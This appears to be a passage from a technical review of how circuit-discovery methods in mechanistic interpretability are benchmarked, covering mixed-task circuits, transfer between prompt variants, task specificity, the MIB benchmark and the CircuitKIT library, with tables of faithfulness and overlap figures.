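- **Arithmetic:** completing "10 + 50 =".
- **Entity binding:** naming the object in a particular box, after a list of which object is in which box.
- **Sequence completion:** continuing a list of names that has appeared before.

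They searched for circuits on each task alone and on half-and-half mixtures of two tasks, always with 600 prompts. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's edges, and the faithfulness measure was the same ratio that MIB uses. These are the EAP-IG results for arithmetic and entity binding in an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
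|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each specialised circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on both tasks as the specialised ones. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search apparently combined parts of two mechanisms into one circuit, and the circuit's high faithfulness did not reveal this.

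EAP-IG produced mixed circuits of this kind for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and each circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The prompts don't have to be mixed evenly. In GPT-2 small, one mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts was only 30% IOI, but its circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the circuit from IOI prompts alone.

Plain EAP showed the effect in seven of nine combinations. In Llama, its mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it largely left out entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing can happen, not that it always does. Circuit size may also matter, because 5% of the edges in a model as large as Llama-3.1 8B leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms. A much smaller edge limit might force the search to leave one out.

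### Variants of the same task

Researchers rarely mix two tasks on purpose, so the more practical question is whether prompts for one task can differ from each other the way prompts for two tasks do. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some changed the complexity (three people instead of two), some the syntax (passive instead of active, or a different position for the queried item), and some the vocabulary ("Person X" instead of "John"). They compared only variants that differed in just one of these respects.

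For variants $i$ and $j$, they found a circuit on each and calculated how much worse $i$'s circuit does on $j$'s prompts than $j$'s own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, $D_j$ is the set of test prompts for variant $j$, and $f$ is faithfulness. Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than chance differences between samples of test prompts would explain. That margin was typically about 0.06. The table counts the pairs of variants across all three models:

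| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 transfer one way and 4 transfer neither way. Sequence completion has no failures. How well one set of prompts represents a task therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

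The clearest failure is between IOI with names and IOI with letters, where circuits don't transfer in either direction in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found with names scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, while the circuit found with letters scores 0.83. Exact edge patching gives a similar result (0.62 against 0.90), so the failure isn't specific to EAP-IG. However, the letter prompts end in "to Person" and the model has to add "Y", which could reasonably be called a slightly different task.

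Other failures are marginal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entity-binding circuits for the fourth and eighth items fail to transfer in either direction, but one of the two shortfalls is 0.059, just above the margin of 0.053.

The margin also fails to account for the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, though it does account for the choice of test prompts. A second search on the same variant could return a noticeably better or worse circuit. The GPT-2 results suggest that this matters. On passive IOI sentences, the circuit found on active sentences that name the giver first scores 0.85, while the circuit found on passive sentences scores only 0.52. A search that misses so much on its own prompts could also return a circuit that scores low on another variant, even if the mechanism is the same. Finding two circuits on separate samples of one variant, and testing each on the other's prompts, would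 show how large such shortfalls can be.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and then finding a circuit for each group. Their version of this works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with an existing method such as EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of top edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and cluster the prompts by similarity.
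4. Run the usual circuit search on each cluster.

In tests, the algorithm received prompts from a mixture of tasks, without labels showing which task each prompt came from. In all three models, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from IOI clusters did well on IOI prompts and scored close to zero on sequence completion, and the reverse held for the other clusters. A control split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes. The circuits from these groups worked on both tasks, as expected from mixed data.

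Within a task, the method is less reliable. For the seven pairs of variants that transfer in neither direction, clustering kept the two variants mostly apart. In four of these pairs, each cluster's circuit clearly worked on only one variant, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the pattern from clustering was not consistently clearer than the pattern from random groups. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters to match the number of variants, because the algorithm's own rule typically chose ten clusters when there were only two or three variants.

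Prompts in separate clusters don't necessarily use separate mechanisms either. In Llama, clustering perfectly separated additions of two numbers from additions of three, yet the circuit found on each set works as well on the other set as that set's own circuit. The scores probably reflect the prompts' different layouts. Rai and colleagues treat clusters as hypotheses to test by checking whether circuits transfer between them, which seems right.

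### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words in their prompts were, which shouldn't affect the procedure. In their main task, the model has to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Given A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, it should produce D. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the model's training data, and added a control condition that sampled from all four. All the words were lower case, and their lengths matched across the bands.

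They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits look specialised at first sight, because circuits from different bands share fewer edges than circuits from the same band, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words are bigger.

Frequency has a detectable effect on which edges the search selects, but it is tiny compared with the variation from rerunning the search. In Pythia-1.4B, the average edge overlap is 0.385 between two circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between two from different bands.

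Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges unique to one band help specifically with that band. They started with the edges that all five conditions share, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others, or 97% as much. In the other models the figure was 81–96%, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words.

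They also looked for a core set of edges that would be sufficient in every band. The edges present in all five conditions recovered only 67% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger set of edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters, but an edge in this set can be missing from up to two conditions. The models seem to have several interchangeable routes, with ACDC keeping a different selection each time, so very few edges survive every search.

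An intervention on the whole model also suggests that the bands share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the internal state at the final position with the state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But they reported this result for the layer where the swap worked best, usually near the end of the network (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). The state may already contain the answer by then. If so, the swap shows that the model represents answers in the same way across bands, but not that it computes them in the same way.

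To test whether their pipeline could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two known routes. A cue at the start signals whether a small transformer should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six trained models, they first confirmed by direct ablation that copying depends on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. The pipeline then separated the routes in all six. Circuits for the same route had an overlap of 0.79 and those for different routes 0.21, and edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The pipeline can therefore detect large differences, but two versions of one procedure would be harder to tell apart than copying and memory.

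They repeated the main analysis on subject-verb agreement with another 75 circuits. Edges specific to one band again helped the other bands almost as much as their own, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.99 for the bands with matched word lengths.

### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

The same study found that a common way of testing circuits can hide how incomplete they are. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head C but omits the edge from A to head D. An edge-level test replaces the signal from A to D with its counterfactual value. A source-level test leaves all of A's output intact, because A belongs to the circuit. If the model relies on the edge from A to D, the circuit fails the edge-level test but can still pass the source-level one.

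Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges shared by all five conditions. Source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B (about 97% versus 12%). The shared edges form a very incomplete circuit in the larger model, so the gap may differ for other circuits. Still, a good source-level score is weak evidence that a method has found the right connections. A study that used only source-level tests could also conclude that the small set of shared edges was sufficient and miss that different searches had found different routes.

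MIB partly avoids the problem by counting all of a component's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size. A source-level score is still a reasonable measure of which components matter, as long as it isn't treated as evidence about particular edges.

### Why edge overlap can't decide the matter

Rai and colleagues found several mechanisms within a task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits for one mechanism. These results can both be right, although they seem to disagree, because the two studies change different things. Going from common to rare words doesn't change the copying rule. Adding a third person or asking about the eighth box instead of the first changes what the model has to keep track of, so a different procedure is more likely. Neither result is enough to predict what a new kind of variation will do.

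They agree that comparing edges is not enough. These are pairs of circuits from the two studies:

| Prompts compared | Model | Edge overlap | Do the circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers or three | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.36 | Both ways |
| IOI with names or letters | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.38 | Neither way |
| IOI with three people or an extra sentence | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.47 | Neither way |
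| Asking about the fourth item or the eighth | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | Neither way |
| Copying words from different frequency bands (average) | Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Mostly |

In Llama, the pair that transfers both ways has the lowest overlap. Among all 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for those that transfer both ways and 0.55 for those that transfer only one way. High overlap doesn't establish a shared mechanism either, since the name-copying head in GPT-2 small can receive different signals through the same connections.

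Transfer is a better test, but one-way transfer, the most common outcome in Rai and colleagues' experiment, has several possible explanations. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight items scores 0.27 on questions about the last, compared with 0.93 for the last item's own circuit. The circuit for the last item scores 1.22 on questions about the first, compared with 0.80 for the first item's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for the last item may include the one for the first, or that the two may be distinct and partly overlap.

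A score of 1.22 also means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Under the transfer rule, only a score that is too low counts as a failure, so this one counts as a success. Under CMD, it would count as an error of 0.22. In some one-way transfers, the circuit may therefore push towards the right answer without reproducing what the model does on those prompts.

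Differences in circuit size can produce the same pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reach 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reach only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the smaller circuits. The asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same share of edges, so circuit size can't directly explain their results. That share may still be more than an easy variant needs and barely enough for a hard one.

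To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could remove from the circuit that transfers any edges that the other circuit lacks. If it then failed only on the harder prompts, that would suggest that both sets of prompts use a shared mechanism and the harder ones need an extra part. If it failed on both sets, the two circuits might be alternatives, either of which the model could use for the easier prompts.

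A benchmark with one set of prompts per task can't address any of these questions. It would give the mixed arithmetic and entity-binding circuit a high score if someone had labelled the mixture as one task. MIB's private IOI prompts don't help, since they change only the names and objects. Testing each circuit on several prompt variants would show whether it works only for one sentence structure. The benchmark would also need to rerun every search on fresh prompts from the same variant, because ordinary differences between searches could otherwise be mistaken for differences in mechanism.

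## What a handful of tasks can show about a method

Even if all the prompts for a task shared one mechanism, a benchmark would still cover only a few tasks. MIB averages over 11 model-task pairs, and Mueller and colleagues hope it will help researchers learn which methods "tend to be best in general, regardless of downstream application". A good average is direct evidence only about those pairs. Adding a thousand IOI sentences would make the IOI score more precise but add no information about other tasks.

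If two methods are equally good overall, so that each is equally likely to win on any new task, one of them will still win all five of MIB's tasks 1 time in 16 (2 × 1/2⁵). EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on all five by CPR. By CMD, if we average the public scores within each task, EAP-IG-inputs leads on IOI and arithmetic, trails on MCQA and ARC Challenge, and ties on ARC Easy. The 1-in-16 figure also treats the tasks as independent random draws from everything language models do. Winning all five is weaker evidence than that figure implies, because researchers picked the tasks and three of them use the same multiple-choice format.

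### Which behaviours become tasks

Researchers can only use tasks that their tools can handle. CircuitKIT, a software library by Seth and colleagues, checks whether a dataset meets its requirements before searching for a circuit. The checks include whether the original and counterfactual prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the answer is a single token, and whether the model already gets enough answers right. CircuitKIT gives datasets that fail badly a red verdict, meaning they are unsuitable for circuit discovery.

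The prompts have to match in length because EAP and EAP-IG subtract activations position by position. MIB has the other two requirements as well. It excludes prompts with worked examples because Mueller and colleagues consider learning from examples hard to separate from the task itself. Leaving them out tends to keep prompts short.

The need for a matched counterfactual rules out some kinds of behaviour. CircuitKIT has 16 built-in tasks, but it doesn't search for circuits on one of them, following instructions, because that task has no natural counterfactual. If a prompt asks for a poem of exactly four lines, it is unclear what small change to the prompt would make a specific different token correct. Seth and colleagues think circuit discovery has mostly stayed on a few standard tasks because matched prompts are hard to write.

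Li and Subramani take four of their six tasks from MIB. They acknowledge that none of the six involves generating text or working through several steps, and that such tasks may show different trends. Open-ended answers are also missing, and the accuracy requirement removes most of the failures that someone diagnosing a model might want to explain.

None of these sources tested whether methods would rank differently on the missing behaviours, but there are reasons to expect that they would. In a long answer, the original and counterfactual runs soon produce different text, so their positions no longer correspond. A component that keeps a paragraph on topic may not affect its first word, so a single-token measure would miss it. And when every prompt comes with a good counterfactual, the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can work without one, as information flow routes can and EAP can't.

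Evidence on tasks with many right answers is limited. The method in *IBCircuit* (2026), which learns a mask over the model's components, recovered the human-found circuit for IOI better than older methods did, but it did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. The paper suggests that Greater-Than was harder to learn because any later year is correct. That is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the reference circuit for Greater-Than contains many edges that have no effect.

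### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can also score well on a task without being very specific to it. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, MCQA, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B.

For each of 1,000 prompts, they scored every unit of the model and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit, $S$, consists of the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. They then measured two properties.

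**Consistency** is how much of each prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts, then

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has ten units and eight of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 80%.

**Specificity** is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks,

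$$\text{Specificity gap for } A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

Li and Subramani also measured necessity, using zero ablation and 200 other prompts per task. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of units of the same size and type, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

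| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The same heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts, but with EAP-IG, performance on a task drops by about the same amount whichever task's circuit one removes. Few neurons recur across prompts, but ablating those that do hurts their own task far more than the others. Mean ablation gave similar results, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

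The choice of method changed the component circuits more than the choice of task did. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, and for Gemma 2 the search returned identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching have an overlap of only 0.23.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the tokens that carry the content of the problem: digits in addition, truth values in Boolean logic, names in IOI. Li and Subramani suggest that such components do general-purpose work. They also warn against treating shared components as proof of a shared algorithm, an inference that earlier studies of related tasks had made.

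#### How much the component result proves

Part of the low specificity comes from the size of the components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit has room for 24. EAP-IG filled 20 to 24 of those places with MLP blocks, depending on the task, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of them would probably ruin performance on any task. When circuits contained only 1% of the components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

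The same problem affects necessity. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for a random control set of the same type. The necessity figures for EAP-IG's component circuits therefore can't all come from matched controls.

The neuron circuits are also much smaller relative to the model, averaging 2,242 of 239,616 neurons (less than 1%) in Gemma 2 2B. When Li and Subramani started from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, the average gap for EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. A comparison at matched sizes would show how much of the contrast between components and neurons is due to the amount removed.

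Some tasks don't fit the pattern. Two of the models got only 57% and 64% on Boolean logic, where guessing gives about 50%, so ablation could do little measurable damage. The components that appeared only in the addition circuit mainly affected addition. Removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this result in Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active units. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts also did not hurt performance, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the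 name vary from prompt to prompt. However, the second ablation removed roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, so the larger number removed may account for some of the difference.

#### Why more tasks would not reveal the problem

A method could return the same set of general-purpose components for every task. If the set were large enough, it could be faithful on each of MIB's tasks, and the method would get a good average score. Adding twenty more tasks wouldn't expose the problem, because the method would score well on those too. Someone would have to test the circuit for one task on another to see that it isn't specific to its task.

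The result also depends on the test. Li and Subramani remove the circuit, while MIB's test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. Removing a circuit will damage every task if the circuit includes even one component that every task needs. To pass MIB's test on another task, a circuit would have to include everything that task needs. Rai and colleagues used this kind of test to run arithmetic edge circuits on entity binding, and the circuits failed. So neither Li and Subramani's result nor MIB's published scores establish whether MIB's edge circuits are specific to their tasks.

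MIB's organisers could check this without new data, because they test Llama-3.1 on all five tasks. They could score each circuit submitted for that model on the four tasks it was not meant for. Small circuits would be the most informative, since a circuit with half of the model's edges, the size CMD weights most heavily, may be large enough to perform several tasks.

### The case for a small suite

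MIB is small but broader than earlier work. Mueller and colleagues point out that papers introducing methods and metrics usually cover only one or two tasks and one or two models. They also concede that any set of tasks will be incomplete.

Their main argument for standard data is that the counterfactual largely defines the task, so everyone has to use the same one. This is a good reason to fix the counterfactuals within a comparison, but it doesn't make the result general, since the ranking of methods may change with the kind of counterfactual.

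Adding the less-studied MCQA and ARC made the comparison fairer, but both use four-option questions, so they add less variety than two unrelated tasks would. The private test split guards against tuning a circuit to the test prompts, but the tasks themselves are all public.

Mueller and colleagues also call MIB a "living benchmark" that they intend to expand as the field advances. This plan won't answer the complaint about breadth until the new tasks exist, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists the same four tasks and four language models for the circuit track as the original paper. The shared task's organisers said they would like to see the methods compared on more fine-grained sets of prompts. Someone will also have to rerun the older methods on each new task, or the averages will cover different tasks for different methods.

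### Making tasks from users' own data

CircuitKIT adds breadth in another way, by letting users turn their own datasets into tasks. A user with a spreadsheet of countries and capitals writes a template such as "The capital of {country} is", and the software fills it in row by row. The user can supply a second template for the counterfactuals or have the software generate them, for example by swapping one named person or place for another. If there are no counterfactuals, CircuitKIT can use IBCircuit or contextual decomposition, which don't need them.

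The library offers three scores that bear on generality:

- **Stability** is the overlap between circuits found on different random samples of the same data, together with the rank correlation of their scores.
- **Robustness** is the circuit's score on altered prompts divided by its score on the originals. Some alterations, such as a paraphrase, keep the right answer and others change it.
- **Transfer** is the circuit's faithfulness on a related task divided by its faithfulness on the task where it was found.

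Seth and colleagues tested stability on IOI and Greater-Than in six models, using EAP-IG and three samples of the data. The average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92, but these circuits kept about 70% of the model's components. Two random selections of that size would have an expected overlap of about 0.54, because they share 49% of the components and together cover 91%. The circuits overlap more than chance would predict, but the test gives little evidence about the stability of small circuits.

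The custom-data route has one worked example, a 334-row file that comes with the library. It was tested on one model (Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct) with one random seed. The model reads harmful and harmless requests and answers "No" or "Yes". The software dropped 69 rows because their two prompts had different lengths. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests when counterfactual values replaced everything outside the circuit. Under zero ablation, the isolated circuit leaned towards "Yes" on harmful requests.

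The circuit's score didn't change under paraphrase and changed by only 0.05 when the software swapped who did what to whom. But CircuitKIT rejected alterations that changed a prompt's length, so the robustness test covered only the mildest rewordings. The example shows that the software can start from a file and produce a scored circuit. It is still subject to the old restrictions, though, since it reduces a refusal, which would normally take a model a sentence or more, to a single token.

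Seth and colleagues report no transfer results. The transfer ratio can also favour bad circuits. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3 on both tasks gets a perfect 1, while one that falls from 0.9 to 0.8 gets 0.89. A circuit made of components that every task needs would also score well. Good transfer to a related task means more if the circuit fails on unrelated ones, and CircuitKIT can check both by producing a table of every circuit's score on every task.

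One experiment by Seth and colleagues is relevant to the hope of finding the best methods "regardless of downstream application". They used ten ways of ranking components to decide which 30% of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to remove, then tested the smaller model on yes-or-no questions. IBCircuit's ranking preserved 99% of the original accuracy, EAP's 87% and EAP-IG's 57%, compared with 52% for random removal. Rankings with higher faithfulness tended to give worse results (a rank correlation of −0.78). Seth and colleagues stress that this is one model and one task. Still, a researcher who chose EAP-IG for its MIB average to shrink this model would have lost much more accuracy on these questions than with plain EAP.

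### Designs that would test breadth

The most direct test would use tasks that a method's developers have never seen. *MechRL* (2026) uses a design of this kind, training a reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits on twelve tasks, then freezing it and running it on seven others. On multiple-choice questions, the frozen agent found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.87 and 819 edges. After eighty more rounds of training on that task, the agent found one with a faithfulness of 0.93 and 700 edges. The paper also trained agents from scratch on the held-out tasks, because success on a task that is easy to learn from any starting point would not be evidence of transfer.

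Developers could follow the same plan for the settings of methods that don't learn from other tasks. They would choose the number of steps, the sparsity penalty and the rule for selecting edges on one group of tasks, then keep them fixed for the rest. MIB's organisers can't easily hide a task at present, because entrants need the prompts to find the circuits themselves. To make that possible, entrants would have to submit code for the organisers to run.

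Using several counterfactuals per prompt would show which results depend on the choice of counterfactual. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) did this for protein models on detecting repeated stretches in an amino-acid sequence. It found circuits using several kinds of counterfactual, including shuffled sequences and substitutions based on a standard table of amino-acid similarity, then scored each circuit using the other kinds. Faithfulness stayed comparable, although some counterfactuals led to larger circuits.

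We can't assume this for other tasks, given how much the choice of counterfactual changes which heads matter in IOI. MIB's multiple-choice data already include counterfactuals that reorder the options and others that relabel them, and Li and Subramani used the reordered ones. Reordering moves the right answer from D to another letter, so a circuit has to include whatever tracks its position. Benchmarks should report the scores for each counterfactual separately, because an average would combine measurements of different things.

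Scores also need error bars that reflect variation in the search as well as in the test prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They reran the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks in three models, and varied the wording, the counterfactuals and the methods' settings. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes. Even exact patching scores for a single edge in GPT-2 small varied widely from one IOI prompt to the next. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuits change.

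Resampling prompts measures uncertainty within a task, but variation between tasks matters more for a claim about methods in general. In MIB's public scores, the difference in CMD between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs averages almost zero across the five tasks. A standard 95% interval for that average runs from about 0.037 in EAP's favour to 0.034 in favour of EAP-IG-inputs. Both methods have an average CMD of about 0.08, so these tasks can't rule out a fairly large advantage for either. If other tasks varied as much as these five, estimating the average difference to within 0.01 would take more than thirty tasks.
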